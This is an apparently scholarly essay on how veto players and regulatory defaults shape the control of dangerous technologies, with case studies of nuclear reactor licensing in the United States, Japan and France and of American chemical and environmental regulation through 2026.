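Veto players also have to recognise the shared harm. One who doubts that the technology caused the harm, or expects the harm to pass, will not give up anything to remove it. Disputes over evidence can therefore turn a case of decay back into deadlock.

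### How a permissive default gains defenders

The analysis so far has held the veto players' ideal points fixed while the technology changed. But laws also affect politics, which political scientists call policy feedback. Hacker thinks policies last longer when they encourage large organisations with high set-up costs, benefit sizeable organised groups, and lead people to make long-term plans around them. Social Security mobilised older Americans, who are well placed to resist cuts. Cash assistance for the poor created only a weak and scattered constituency, which could not unite to defend the programme when Congress overhauled it in 1996.

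A permissive default for a technology can meet all of Hacker's conditions. Companies build factories, investors expect a return, workers train for the new jobs, and customers come to rely on the product. Each group then has something to lose from a restriction and can lobby a legislator who holds a veto or casts a pivotal vote.

Changes in veto players' preferences help to explain the Collingridge dilemma, in which a technology has become hard to control by the time its harms are known. Suppose that the most lenient veto player's ideal point was 30 when the technology was new, where higher numbers mean stricter rules, and that the growth of a local industry has since moved it to 15. The players could once have agreed to tighten a policy set at 20, but this player would now block the change, even though nobody has created a new veto. Evidence of harm may push this player back towards strictness,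 so the severity of the dilemma depends partly on whether people learn about the harm faster than they invest in the product.

Restrictive defaults can also gain defenders. A company that has paid for an expensive licence may not want its rivals to enter more cheaply, and the licensing agency's staff depend on the licensing system for their careers. Restrictive and permissive defaults are not quite symmetrical, though, because a product that nobody has been allowed to sell has investors who hope to profit from it but no customers who would miss it.

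But drift also creates opponents. Galvin and Hacker argue that some of its most important political effects come from the people it harms. The groups that originally backed a policy have to adapt or fade away, and new groups form around problems that the old ones did not address. In the four American cases they studied, drift eventually ended in major legislation in health care and welfare, but not in labour law or disability insurance. Because they chose only cases in which drift had occurred, these results can't show how often opponents prevent it or how often they win.

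Even when opponents organise, the outdated law limits what they can do. If they cannot amend it, they usually seek new rules or institutions where their adversaries have less power to block them. Because the old law stays in force, these workarounds tend to create complications, and sometimes new conflicts between older and newer groups.

Opponents also cannot count on the public to notice drift, because it is usually gradual. To blame it on a blocked amendment, campaigners have to persuade voters that things would have gone better if the amendment had passed, which is much harder than pointing to an accident.

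## Approval before use, and the case of nuclear power

A company that needs permission before using a product must win agreement, just as reformers must to update an old law. How much this holds back a dangerous technology depends on how many bodies must agree and whether any of them can act alone.

### Approvals in series and in parallel

The economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz compared two ways of reviewing projects in a 1986 article, *The Architecture of Economic Systems*. In a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if every reviewer approves it, while in a polyarchy one reviewer's approval is enough. Because reviewers make mistakes, a hierarchy accepts fewer bad projects than a polyarchy, but also fewer good ones.

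Suppose five reviewers judge products independently, and each approves 40 per cent of harmful products and 90 per cent of safe ones. If all five must approve, about 1 per cent of harmful products (0.4⁵) and 59 per cent of safe ones (0.9⁵) get through. If one approval is enough, 92 per cent of harmful products get through, along with nearly every safe one.

Each extra reviewer in a series stops fewer harmful products than the one before. A second reviewer cuts the share of harmful products that pass from 40 to 16 per cent, while the share of safe ones falls only from 90 to 81. The fifth stops another 1.5 per cent of all harmful products and 6.6 per cent of all safe ones. If companies submit equal numbers of each, the fifth reviewer is worth having only if approving a harmful product does more than four times as much harm as blocking a safe one. A reactor that might melt down near a city could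 easily meet that condition, but many products would not.

Safety rules must pass veto points too. If a good rule needs approval from a committee, two legislative chambers, an executive and a court, and has a 70 per cent chance at each, it takes effect only 17 per cent of the time. Its supporters can try again, and four independent attempts would give them slightly better than even odds of succeeding at least once. But later attempts are rarely independent, because the same opponents are usually still in place.

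Federal systems often let several governments act in parallel. If any one of five states can act alone, and each independently has a 20 per cent chance of doing so, the chance that at least one acts is 67 per cent. That helps people who want a restriction somewhere, although a state's ban normally applies only within its borders. The same odds are alarming if the action cannot be contained, such as releasing a dangerous organism.

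The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this danger the unilateralist's curse in a 2016 article. If several well-meaning laboratories could each release the organism, and each estimates whether the benefits outweigh the harm, the one that most overestimates the benefits will go ahead even if most of the others correctly hold back. The more laboratories there are, the more likely one is to make a large enough mistake. Requiring everyone's consent would solve this problem, but the most pessimistic laboratory could then block something useful. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people in this position should defer to the group's judgement to some extent, even when they could act alone.

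All these figures assume that the five reviewers decide independently. But reviewers who rely on the same test data, perhaps supplied by the manufacturer, will tend to make the same mistakes. The table shows what happens if all five share one decision half the time and decide independently otherwise, which gives a correlation of 0.5 between any two reviewers' decisions.

| Outcome | Independent decisions | Correlation of 0.5 | Identical decisions |
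|---|---|---|---|
| A harmful product passes five reviewers | 1% | 21% | 40% |
| A safe product passes five reviewers | 59% | 75% | 90% |
| A good safety rule passes five gates | 17% | 43% | 70% |
| At least one of five states acts | 67% | 44% | 20% |

Correlation between the gates' decisions weakens the screening of harmful products most, making them about twenty times as likely to pass. Five agencies that all read the same report offer much less protection than their number suggests. Correlation also helps good rules pass, because a legislature and an executive that share a view act more like a single gate.

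### How American reactor licensing became harder

Nuclear power is the strongest case for the claim that veto points slow dangerous technology. The default was restrictive, many bodies could object, and new construction in the United States almost stopped. Delmas and Heiman (2001) report in *Government Credible Commitment to the French and American Nuclear Power Industries* that American utilities ordered 231 reactors up to 1974, only 15 in the next three years, and none for the rest of the century. Utilities cancelled 134 reactors between 1970 and 1989.

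A utility needed a construction permit to begin building and an operating licence to run the finished plant. Being refused an operating licence was the greater risk for investors, because they had spent most of the money by then. State commissions also decided how much of the cost a utility could recover from its customers. Only the federal government could regulate reactor safety, but the Supreme Court held that a state could ban new reactors on economic grounds. California had already done so, citing the unknown cost of storing spent fuel.

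Most of this structure was already in place when the industry was booming. In the 1950s and 1960s the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated reactors, worked closely with the utilities and with a single congressional committee. All three wanted more reactors. Benson (2022) describes how this alliance broke up in the 1970s in *Splitting the Uranium Triangle*. Congress gave the regulatory work to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which had no duty to promote the industry, and then abolished the committee. According to Delmas and Heiman, more than a dozen committees came to share the old committee's powers.

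Many accounts treat a lawsuit over the Calvert Cliffs reactors in Maryland as the turning point. In 1971 a federal appeals court ruled that the commission had to prepare its own environmental impact statements instead of relying on the utility's reports. Construction permit reviews averaged 14 months for permits issued before the ruling and 33 months for applications filed after it. The average for operating licences rose from 21 months to 82. Benson cautions against attributing all of the increase to the court, because reviews had begun to lengthen in the late 1960s.

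Benson's records contain no rejected applications for construction permits, because utilities withdrew the ones that were going badly. At Bodega Bay in California and Ravenswood in New York City, utilities gave up after the commission's staff indicated that approval was unlikely. A count of formal refusals would therefore miss most of a veto's effect.

### Japan and France

Linda Cohen, Mathew McCubbins and Frances Rosenbluth compared the United States with Japan in a 1995 chapter, *The Politics of Nuclear Power in Japan and the United States*. Japanese utilities built reactors faster and more cheaply, cancelled none, and kept starting new ones after American utilities had stopped ordering them. The chapter attributes much of this to the number of veto players. According to Wikisum's summary, *Cohen, McCubbins, and Rosenbluth*, Japan had one veto player, the long-ruling Liberal Democratic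 Party (LDP), while the United States had many, each with its own constituency.

This difference affected investment in two ways. More American officials had to approve each project, which meant more studies and reports. Also, nobody in the United States could promise a utility that the rules would stay the same until it finished building, because any court or state commission might turn against the project halfway through. The LDP could make that promise for as long as it expected to stay in power.

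New York State and Suffolk County, for example, fought the completed Shoreham reactor on Long Island because they thought residents could not evacuate in an accident. The reactor never operated commercially.

Japan also had local opponents, but the national government paid them. *The Subnational Political Economy of Power Plants* (Benson, 2019) summarises the chapter's account of a national scheme that sent money to towns, fishermen and farmers near the plants. Such bargains are easier to strike when one party can deliver what it promises. *Site Fights*, Daniel Aldrich's work on controversial facilities, cites the chapter for a further explanation, that closed hearings and procedures kept opponents out. Payments and closed hearings are distinct from having few veto players, although having few may make both easier to maintain.

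France resembles Japan as the chapter describes it. French opponents of nuclear power were at least as strong as those in America. French public support for nuclear power fell from 74 per cent in 1974 to 47 per cent in 1978, and a protest at the Creys-Malville site in 1977 left one person dead and a hundred injured. But opponents had few places to intervene, because the president and the ministries set nuclear policy and parliament generally went along. Courts twice suspended construction permits, and the highest administrative court lifted both suspensions within six months. In the United States, the number of suits against the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, including pending cases, rose from 15 in 1975 to 83 in 1982. *Political Frames and Legal Activity* (2024), which also covers West Germany and Sweden, likewise finds that centralisation influenced how much anti-nuclear groups litigated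 and what they achieved.

French utilities cancelled only two reactors. Between 1974 and 1984, French plants ran 5.5 months late on average, and American plants ran 33.9 months later than that. Delay is expensive because a utility pays interest on its loans for years before it can sell any electricity from the plant. Delmas and Heiman cite an estimate that interest in 1987 came to $296 per kilowatt of capacity in the United States and $171 in France.

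Pielke (2026), in *Can America Build Nuclear Again?*, uses a similar comparison to argue that the rise in American costs was a policy choice. American plants completed in the 1960s took 40 to 60 months to build, and by the late 1970s the same reactor types routinely took 150 to 200. Reactors in France's standard 900-megawatt series typically took 65 to 90 months.

The comparison shows that such delays were not inevitable, but it doesn't show that vetoes caused them. France had one state-owned utility building the same design repeatedly, while the United States had dozens of utilities and four suppliers of reactor systems. France also had few alternatives to imported fuel. In America, demand for electricity fell short of forecasts after the oil shocks, so many utilities no longer needed the plants they had ordered. Delmas and Heiman cite a study which found that share prices tended to rise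 when American utilities cancelled reactors. They accept that their evidence on costs is open to challenge.

### Decentralisation, cost and construction time

Benson's 2019 study addresses some of these problems with data on 1,340 power plants of all kinds worldwide. It measures decentralisation with an index of how much authority regional governments have over their own territory, which runs from 0 to about 24. Because decentralised countries might be expensive places to build anything, Benson asks whether decentralisation raises costs more for the kinds of plant that neighbours tend to oppose, after allowing for national income and the plant's size and technology.

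In the most democratic countries, each extra point on the index is associated with a 4 per cent rise in the cost of a nuclear plant and a 2.5 per cent rise in its construction time. An increase of one standard deviation, about 7 points, corresponds to costs about a third higher and construction about a fifth longer. Hydroelectric dams show a similar pattern. For oil and gas plants, which attract less opposition, the effect on cost is close to zero. In less democratic countries, decentralisation is still associated with slower nuclear construction but not with higher costs.

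These results fit the brake claim, but both the evidence and the theory have limits. The nuclear estimates use only 251 plants for cost and 356 for construction time, and the study has no direct measure of local opposition. Benson also admits that decentralised countries may, for other reasons, be worse at building large, complicated projects such as nuclear plants and dams. The theory also does not explain why wind and solar farms cost more in decentralised countries that are only partly democratic, and slightly less in the most democratic ones.

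The study also compares American states, using plants that utilities began in the 1960s and 1970s. Where state policy was one standard deviation more liberal, reactors cost about 21 per cent more and took about 8 per cent longer to build. Benson finds no significant effect on coal plants, which many environmentalists of the time preferred to reactors. But the coal estimate is too imprecise to rule out an effect on cost as large as the nuclear one.

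In a later article, *Global Divergence in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (2022), Benson observes that a few multinational firms dominate the industry, yet construction times have lengthened in Western countries and stayed short in East Asia. Benson argues that the power of subnational governments partly explains the difference, which seems reasonable given the evidence so far. Regional vetoes probably added to the cost of reactors, but no study here isolates how much.

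### Reactors that had their licences

American experience since the 1980s suggests that approvals were not the only obstacle. In 1989 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission created a combined licence, which settles most questions about construction and operation before building starts. This removed much of the risk that a finished plant would not get permission to run.

The first new reactors to finish under this system, Vogtle 3 and 4 in Georgia, received their licences in 2012 and entered service in 2023 and 2024. They cost about $35 billion, or roughly $15,700 per kilowatt, by Pielke's figures. The owners originally expected to pay about $14 billion. Utilities in South Carolina also received licences for two reactors of the same design, but abandoned them in 2017 after spending about $9 billion. In both cases construction began before the detailed design was complete, a practice that industry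 critics had blamed for earlier overruns.

Safety requirements added to the cost of these projects, since a licence can commit them to an expensive design. But a country that removed every remaining veto might still build few reactors.

The government has recently tried to speed up licensing. Congress passed the ADVANCE Act in 2024 to modernise reviews, and a presidential order of May 2025 told the commission to decide applications for new reactors within eighteen months. In December 2025 its staff finished the safety review of TerraPower's application for a permit to build a reactor in Wyoming. The review took about eighteen months instead of the planned twenty-seven. But Pielke noted in June 2026 that American nuclear generation had been flat for two decades, while China's had grown by almost 800 per cent from a very low base. Faster reviews will affect output only if companies can build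 reactors at a price that customers will pay.

### What the delay bought

Delaying a dangerous technology is worthwhile if people use the extra time to make it safer. In *Splitting the Uranium Triangle*, Benson tested whether this happened with nuclear power, using monthly counts of the safety incidents reported by 115 American reactors from 1984 to 2020. Benson compared reactors operating in the same year to see whether those that had waited longer for their licences had fewer incidents, after allowing for age, size, ownership and the builders' experience.

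A 1 per cent longer review for an operating licence was associated with 0.4 per cent fewer incident reports. If this relationship held across the rise in review times after Calvert Cliffs, from 21 months to 82, the expected number of reports would fall by 42 per cent. The association remained after several changes to the statistical model.

State governments' interventions in licensing, by contrast, were associated with delay but not with safer reactors. When a state filed one standard deviation more documents in a case, the operating licence tended to take about 9 per cent longer. Benson suspects that states opposed reactors mainly because of politics or the reactors' location, and raised technical objections to support a decision they had already made. If so, the extra veto delayed reactors without improving them, whereas longer examination by the expert agency may have both delayed and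 improved them.

Linda Cohen's 1979 analysis of construction permit hearings had reached a compatible conclusion. She found that most of the delay came from the agency's uncertainty about safety. Objections about preventing or containing accidents were associated with an extra 11 months of delay, while procedural objections had no clear effect. The hearing officers accepted only four major substantive objections out of 103. An anti-nuclear lawyer whom Benson quotes said, "We were gnats flying around the giant's head," which also suggests that the movement had little effect on the industry.

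The best example of learning during the delay is the dispute over emergency cooling, which keeps a reactor's core from melting in an accident. Outside scientists questioned whether the systems would work, and in 1972 the commission began eighteen months of hearings. It then adopted new criteria and applied them to reactors already in operation, which it rarely did with major requirements. This is close to what Collingridge wanted from shared power, because critics exposed a possible mistake while the industry was still fairly small.

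Benson does not claim that longer reviews caused the improvement in safety. A regulator may have spent longer on some plants for reasons that also affected how well they ran. Most of the reported incidents were minor, so the results are weak evidence about the chance of a meltdown. They also cover only reactors that went into operation, and cannot show how dangerous the cancelled ones would have been. Operators evidently learned a great deal while running their plants, since the typical reactor reported 97 per cent fewer incidents in 2020 than in 1984, a much larger improvement than any associated with licensing.

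Any gain in safety also has to be weighed against the harm from whatever replaced the missing reactors. In the 1970s that was often coal, whose smoke kills people every year even without an accident. Louisiana's utility commission refused to let a company recover $1.4 billion spent on the River Bend reactor, partly because a plant burning lignite, a low-grade coal, would have been cheaper. The scientists Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen estimated in 2013 that nuclear power had prevented about 1.8 million deaths from air pollution worldwide by displacing fossil fuels. Their figure depends on what utilities would have built instead, and some cancelled American reactors needed no replacement because demand had fallen. Still, the estimate is large enough that slowing nuclear power may well have caused more deaths than it prevented.

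The calculation with five reviewers left out what customers use in place of a rejected product. The substitute may face fewer vetoes and do more harm, so a restrictive default for one technology can increase the use of a more dangerous one.

### Counting Japan's veto players

Cohen, McCubbins and Rosenbluth counted one veto player in Japan. Hymans (2011), in *Veto Players, Nuclear Energy, and Nonproliferation*, counts at least three at every stage after the first plans of the 1950s. Hymans thinks foreign observers mistook agreement among these players for central control. The first three were the prime minister, the Atomic Energy Commission and private industry. The trade ministry became a fourth in 1978, when it took over the licensing of power plants, and provincial governors became a fifth in the 1990s. Private industry later split into two veto players, the electricity companies and the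 manufacturers.

Part of the disagreement is about definitions. A governor could in practice stop a reactor by refusing a safety agreement with its operator, but the national parliament could override that refusal with a new law. The governor therefore occupied a veto point but was not a veto player by Tsebelis's definition. Hymans counts anyone who can reliably block nuclear policy, including private companies, while Cohen and colleagues count those whose agreement the law ultimately required.

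The two counts also lead to the same prediction about reactors for much of the period. Until the late 1980s, everyone on Hymans's list wanted more reactors, so the extra veto players made little difference. The governors' power began to matter when their views changed after the Chernobyl accident and several smaller accidents in Japan. In 1996 voters in the town of Maki blocked a plant by local referendum, and other towns followed. Japan ended up with about half the reactors that planners in the 1970s had forecast for 2000.

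Hymans's longer list explains more about nuclear weapons. Yasuhiro Nakasone, the politician who did most to found the programme, wanted a prime minister to be able to turn it to military use quickly. But the Atomic Energy Commission had a legal duty to promote peaceful uses, and one of its early members, who later recalled being pressed repeatedly to allow basic research on a bomb, always refused. Private companies came to own most of the country's plutonium and kept much of it in Europe. As prime minister from 1982 to 1987, Nakasone made no significant change to nuclear policy.

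The commissioner's account shows that somebody wanted the research and somebody else stopped it. But public opinion and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which Japan ratified in 1976, also held the country back, and the American alliance reduced its need for a weapon of its own.

The same dispersal of power protected the civilian programme. Governors could keep a new reactor out of their own provinces but could not change national policy. Several called for a national pause in nuclear development, and in 2005 the governor of Fukushima objected to the rush to open a plant for extracting plutonium from spent fuel. The national bodies ignored them. After the Fukushima disaster of 2011, Prime Minister Naoto Kan proposed that Japan give up nuclear power, and the other veto players defeated the idea within hours.

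Hymans, writing a few months after the disaster, expected that policy to survive with only minor changes, and officially much of it did. But Japanese reactors have to stop for regular inspections, and after 2011 their operators could not restart them without new safety checks and, in practice, local consent. By May 2012 every reactor in the country was idle, and most stayed that way for years. Governors who had been unable to close a working reactor could now keep it shut after an inspection by withholding consent.

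## Environmental regulation: chemicals and climate

Unlike nuclear reactors, most industrial chemicals in the United States have never needed approval. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 (TSCA) allowed chemicals already on the market to stay there unless the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) restricted them.

### Old chemicals and new ones

Grandfathering means exempting products already in use from a new legal requirement. About 62,000 chemicals were in commerce when the EPA began its reviews in 1979, according to *Chemical Regulation* (2009), testimony from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress. To restrict one of them, the EPA had to prove that the chemical posed an "unreasonable risk", which the agency took to require an extensive cost-benefit analysis. It then had to choose the least burdensome rule that would give adequate protection.

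The agency also had trouble finding out which chemicals were dangerous. Before it could make a company test an existing chemical, it had to show either that the chemical might pose an unreasonable risk, or that companies made it in large quantities and people or the environment were exposed to it.

By 2009 the EPA had used the Toxic Substances Control Act to restrict five chemicals or groups of chemicals out of the 62,000 that Congress had grandfathered. One was asbestos, and a court had thrown out most of that rule. Many of the 62,000 are surely harmless, so these figures don't show how many the agency should have restricted.

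The default was different for new chemicals. A company had to notify the EPA at least 90 days before making one, and the agency could limit or ban it solely because the company had supplied too little information. In 2005, GAO reported that the EPA had acted to reduce the risks of more than 3,500 of the 32,000 new chemicals companies had submitted, or about 11 per cent. The agency, Congress and the courts were the same for old and new chemicals, so this comparison is unusually good evidence that the default matters.

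The comparison is still imperfect, partly because a company gives way more easily on a product that has no factory or customers yet. The counts also measure how easily the EPA could intervene, not how well it protected people. GAO found that 85 per cent of the notices for new chemicals contained no health or safety test data, so the agency's reviews may have missed a good deal.

Grandfathering can also keep a more dangerous chemical in use, because a safer substitute has to go through a review that the older chemical did not. Similarly, the Clean Air Act of 1970 gave companies a reason to keep old coal plants running, because it set strict federal standards for new power plants but mostly left existing ones to the states. Some of those plants generated the power that cancelled reactors would have supplied. Congress later gave older cigarettes a similar exemption from review.

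### Ten years of work on asbestos

The EPA announced in 1979 that it was considering a rule on asbestos, proposed one in 1986 and issued it in July 1989. The rule would have phased out asbestos in almost all products by the late 1990s. Manufacturers sued in the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi. They argued that the agency had followed a flawed procedure and lacked substantial evidence for the rule (Smith 1991, *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. The Environmental Protection Agency*).

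The court largely agreed. The EPA had compared a ban with doing nothing, but the judges read "least burdensome" to mean that the agency should start with the mildest option, such as a warning label, and move to a stricter one only after showing that the milder one left an unreasonable risk. They also faulted the agency for not studying the dangers of substitutes, such as the risk that cars with asbestos-free brakes might crash more often.

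The court also objected to the rule's cost. The EPA estimated that the rule would save 202 lives, or 148 if future lives are discounted, for between $450 million and $800 million. The average cost of roughly $2 million to $5 million a life looked reasonable, but the court examined individual products and the judges thought parts of the rule absurd. Banning asbestos pipe, for example, would save three lives for $128 million to $227 million, or about $43 million to $76 million each.

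The government did not take the case to the Supreme Court. GAO reported that the EPA completed no further ban or limit on a toxic chemical under that section of the act between 1991 and 2009. Congress could have overruled the judges, and in 2007 the Senate unanimously passed a bill to ban asbestos, but the House never voted on it.

Asbestos meets most of the conditions for showing that vetoes keep permissive rules in place. The harm was well known, the industry fought the rule at an identifiable stage, and the European Union had largely banned the material by 2005. But the number of veto points explains only part of the outcome. A single court was able to stop the rule because Congress had required the agency to prove so much.

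The defeat of the rule also did less to preserve asbestos use than one might expect. American consumption fell from about 800,000 tonnes in 1973 to a few hundred tonnes by 2020, and most of the fall came before the court's decision. Much of the pressure came from people with asbestos diseases, who sued the manufacturers. Gelman (2026), in *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands*, traces the modern litigation to a 1973 ruling for an insulation worker by the same court, the Fifth Circuit. These plaintiffs could make asbestos expensive to sell without changing any regulation.

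### The bargain of 2016

Congress finally rewrote the act in 2016. The House passed the bill by 403 votes to 12 and the Senate by a voice vote, when the parties agreed on little else.

By then the old law no longer suited the chemical industry either. States had begun writing their own restrictions, and retailers were responding to customers who didn't trust federal oversight. The European Union's chemicals law, REACH, had required companies since 2007 to show that they could use their chemicals safely. Manufacturers wanted a federal system credible enough to displace at least some of the state rules. In 2013, Senators Frank Lautenberg, a Democrat who had long sought a stricter law, and David Vitter, a Republican close to the industry, agreed on a compromise that became the basis for the reform.

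This looks more like Callander and Martin's decay than like drift, because the ageing law had come to harm both sides. Environmentalists got a stronger EPA and the industry got limits on future state restrictions, a kind of exchange that the simple veto player model leaves out.

The reform removed the "least burdensome" requirement. The EPA now had to ignore cost when deciding whether a chemical posed an unreasonable risk, though it still had to consider cost when choosing the remedy. It could order tests more easily and had to evaluate existing chemicals on a schedule. Congress also made the default for new chemicals more restrictive. A company can no longer start production just because 90 days have passed, and must wait for the agency's decision on safety.

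For existing chemicals the default stayed permissive. The negotiators made restriction easier without reversing who has to act first.

### Chemical rules in court in 2026

In March 2024 the EPA banned the remaining uses of chrysotile, the only form of asbestos that American companies still imported, with phase-out periods of months to years. The Trump administration began reconsidering the ban in 2025 and, according to Gelman, dropped that effort in July.

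On 19 November 2026 the Fifth Circuit dismissed every challenge to the ban. Chemical companies' associations had argued that it went too far, and a steelworkers' union and several health groups that it left too much out. None of them established standing, which requires showing that the rule injures them or their members in a way that a court could remedy. Engelhardt (2026), in *Texas Chemistry Council v. United States Environmental Protection Agency*, complained that the court had to guess from the industry associations' opening brief who their members were. The union described thousands of exposed workers but did not name any of them.

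The court therefore never decided whether the ban was lawful. The ban is the first on asbestos under the act to survive an appeal, but mainly because its opponents prepared their case badly. The demanding test for standing left in place whatever the EPA had already done, including the gaps that the union and the health groups wanted closed.

Two months earlier, on 15 September, another panel of the same court struck down a rule on methylene chloride in *East Fork Enterprises v. EPA*. This solvent, found in paint strippers, has killed more than 80 people in the United States since 1980. The 2024 rule banned 40 of the solvent's 53 uses and allowed the other 13 under strict limits. Bergeson (2026), in *Appellate Court Grants Industry Petitioners’ Petition for Review and Vacates Methylene Chloride*, notes that during President Trump's first term the EPA found an unreasonable risk to health in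 47 of the 53 uses.

Jones (2026), in *Methylene Chloride Ruling Limits EPA Rule*, describes the court's three main objections to the EPA's methylene chloride rule. The agency had judged the chemical as a whole, but the court wanted a separate finding of unreasonable risk for each use. The judges also thought the agency lacked evidence for its assumption that workers wear no protective equipment. Finally, the act allows restrictions only "to the extent necessary" to remove the risk, so the agency had to justify the severity of each measure. This requirement restores some of the burden Congress tried to lift in 2016 by deleting the words "least burdensome".

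Separate findings give challengers more to attack. If the EPA had a 98 per cent chance of winning on its evidence for each of 40 uses, and the outcomes were independent, it would have only about a 45 per cent chance of defending all 40 bans. The danger is smaller if judges strike down only the bans that fail, but in *East Fork* they struck down the entire rule.

Bloomberg Law's *EPA Reverses Stance in Defense of Ban on Most Uses of Solvent* (2025) reported that the agency, by then under new leadership, had told the judges it would no longer defend two of its legal positions, so the decision wasn't purely a court overruling a regulator. A court can more easily veto a rule when the agency that wrote it has stopped defending parts of it. Still, in *The East Fork Decision*, Bergeson (2026) expects far-reaching effects on other chemical rules, because the court insisted on stronger evidence than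 agencies need under general administrative law. The panel in the asbestos case expressly declined to discuss what *East Fork* means for future challenges.

Courts can also object that a rule is too weak. In May 2026 the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, sent back the EPA's rule on decaBDE, a flame retardant that persists in the environment. The judges found that the EPA had not justified leaving the chemical unregulated in waste water and recycled goods, among other things, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid-Year Update* (2026). But sending back a weak rule adds no restrictions until the agency writes a stronger one, whereas striking down a strict rule frees companies immediately.

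For the same reason, delay favours the seller of an existing chemical. The act requires the EPA to issue a final rule within two years of finding that a chemical poses an unreasonable risk. The agency finished evaluating the solvent 1-bromopropane in August 2020 but had issued no final rule by June 2026, when Beveridge & Diamond also counted fourteen chemicals without even a proposed rule. One is the asbestos already in buildings and equipment, for which the agency has postponed its proposal until June 2027. In July 2026, *EPA pushes back safety requirements for 2 chemicals* (Borst, 2026) reported that the agency had given companies more time to install air monitoring and safety devices, which, like the other delays, required no vote in Congress.

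### An industry that cannot get its own bill passed

Since the 2016 reform, chemical companies have complained about regulatory delay, as environmentalists have. The EPA often takes far longer than 90 days to review a new chemical, and it had 571 submissions waiting in June 2026. In the first half of the year, it found only 13 new substances or uses "not likely" to pose an unreasonable risk and restricted nearly all the others it dealt with.

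Republicans in both chambers of Congress have drafted bills to amend the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA). According to *Proposed TSCA Amendments* (2026), a comparison by the law firm Wiley, the Senate draft focuses on the review of new chemicals and would not significantly change the evaluation of existing ones. The House draft would revise more of the act. The New Lede's *Senate GOP backs speedier chemical reviews; Dems cite health risks* (2026) reports that Republicans defended faster reviews as necessary for American competitiveness.

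Democrats told a hearing in March that they had not taken part in writing the Senate draft. Borst (2026), in *Enthusiasm lacking for Senate Republican TSCA offering*, reported that members of both parties largely agreed it still needed work. Neither chamber's draft had become a formal bill by the end of June. In August more than 30 scientists and health advocates urged the Senate not to weaken the law. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections. Aidala (2026), in *The “Blue Tsunami” Brings Both Familiar Shores and Uncharted Waters*, expected the outgoing Congress to make no substantive changes to the law, though it might still renew the EPA's power to charge companies fees.

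That power was due to expire on 30 September 2026. Losing the money would slow the agency, so approval of new chemicals would take longer and existing ones would stay on sale longer without restrictions. Because the industry wants well-funded reviews of new chemicals, environmentalists have something to bargain with, as they did in 2016, when the industry wanted to displace state rules.

### Comparing countries

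A veto mattered in the cases of asbestos and methylene chloride, but people tend to write about such cases because they are striking. Comparisons between countries can test whether governments with more veto players generally adopt fewer environmental policies.

Nathan Madden's *Green Means Stop* (2014) compares climate policy from 1996 to 2010 in 23 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. Countries with more veto players adopted fewer climate policies. This supports the claim that veto points freeze existing defaults, since the default almost everywhere was to permit greenhouse gas emissions.

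A count of policies is a crude measure, however. A carbon tax that changes what people buy might count the same as a labelling scheme that consumers ignore. A government with few veto players may also adopt a policy, repeal it and adopt another, which raises its total without making its regulation stricter. Australia introduced a carbon price in 2012 and abolished it two years later.

Counting veto players raises the difficulties that Ganghof identified. In Germany, one could count only the two or three parties in a governing coalition, or also include the upper house, whose consent some laws need, and perhaps the Constitutional Court. The total might be anywhere from two to five, and it would not show how far apart the players are on climate policy.

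The study covers 23 countries over fifteen years, which makes 345 country-years, but constitutions hardly change in that time, so it has fewer than 345 independent observations. Any other difference between federal countries with coalition governments and centralised ones could affect the result. Many of the 23 also belong to the European Union and must carry out its climate laws, so their domestic veto players don't decide everything the study attributes to them.

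Even a perfect count of policies wouldn't measure pollution. The United States never passed a comprehensive federal limit on greenhouse gases, yet its carbon dioxide emissions from energy fell by about a fifth between 2005 and 2023, largely because cheap natural gas replaced coal. A government can also pass many rules and enforce few of them.

Studies of environmental outcomes are more favorable to shared power. In *Patterns of Democracy* (1999), Arend Lijphart found that consensus democracies, where several parties usually govern together, had better environmental records than countries where one party governs alone. In a 1999 article comparing seventeen Western democracies, Lyle Scruggs found that environmental performance tended to be better where government, business and unions bargain at the national level. Coalitions usually mean more veto players in Tsebelis's sense, so more vetoes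 don't always bring more pollution.

These studies have much the same weakness as Madden's, but the results are compatible. A government with many veto players may pass fewer measures but keep to them more reliably, and companies may invest more in cleaner equipment if they expect a rule to last. None of these comparisons measured either effect directly.

### Why the pollution laws of the 1970s survived

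American environmental law offers better evidence that vetoes can protect strict rules. Congress passed most of its major pollution statutes in a few years of broad agreement. The Senate approved its version of the Clean Air Act in 1970 by 73 votes to none, and in 1972 both chambers overrode President Nixon's veto of the Clean Water Act by large margins. The Clean Water Act set a restrictive default, under which a factory needs a permit to discharge waste from a pipe into a river.

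The political scientists Christopher Klyza and David Sousa describe in *American Environmental Policy* (2008) how agreement broke down and Congress passed hardly any major environmental legislation after 1990. The same gridlock also blocked attempts to weaken existing laws.

After Republicans won both chambers of Congress in the 1994 elections, the House voted to relax the Clean Water Act, but the Senate never took up the bill. In July 1995, a Senate bill to subject regulations to much stricter cost-benefit tests won 58 votes, two short of the 60 needed to end debate. In 2005, President George W. Bush's plan to replace parts of the Clean Air Act failed in a Senate committee on a 9–9 vote. Opponents stated their reasons openly in each case, and the stage at which each bill failed is easy to identify.

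The old laws could even become stricter without amendment, which Klyza and Sousa call "green drift". Congress had written broad duties into them and let citizens sue an agency that neglected those duties. In 2007 the Supreme Court ruled that greenhouse gases were pollutants under the Clean Air Act, which Congress had passed before climate change was a major political issue. Drift weakens the law in most of Hacker's examples, but here the wording was general enough to cover the new problem, and gridlock made it hard for opponents to narrow that wording.

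The survival of these laws probably saved many lives. By the EPA's figures, American emissions of six common air pollutants fell by 78 per cent between 1970 and 2020, while the economy grew several times over. Technology and the decline of heavy industry explain some of this, but power companies would have had little reason to install sulphur scrubbers without a rule requiring them to cut emissions.

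The same obstacles kept Congress from writing a law designed for the climate. In 2009 the House narrowly passed a bill to limit greenhouse gases with tradable permits, but the Senate never voted on it. Regulators had to work with the 1970 Clean Air Act, and in 2022 the Supreme Court held that the EPA could not use it to make power companies switch from coal to cleaner sources. The act is hard to repeal, but it may be poorly suited to a problem Congress hadn't considered when writing it.

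### Getting round Congress in 2025 and 2026

The protection that Klyza and Sousa describe works best for statutory text. Much of American environmental policy consists of regulations, findings and enforcement decisions made under statutes, and a president can change many of these without sixty votes in the Senate.
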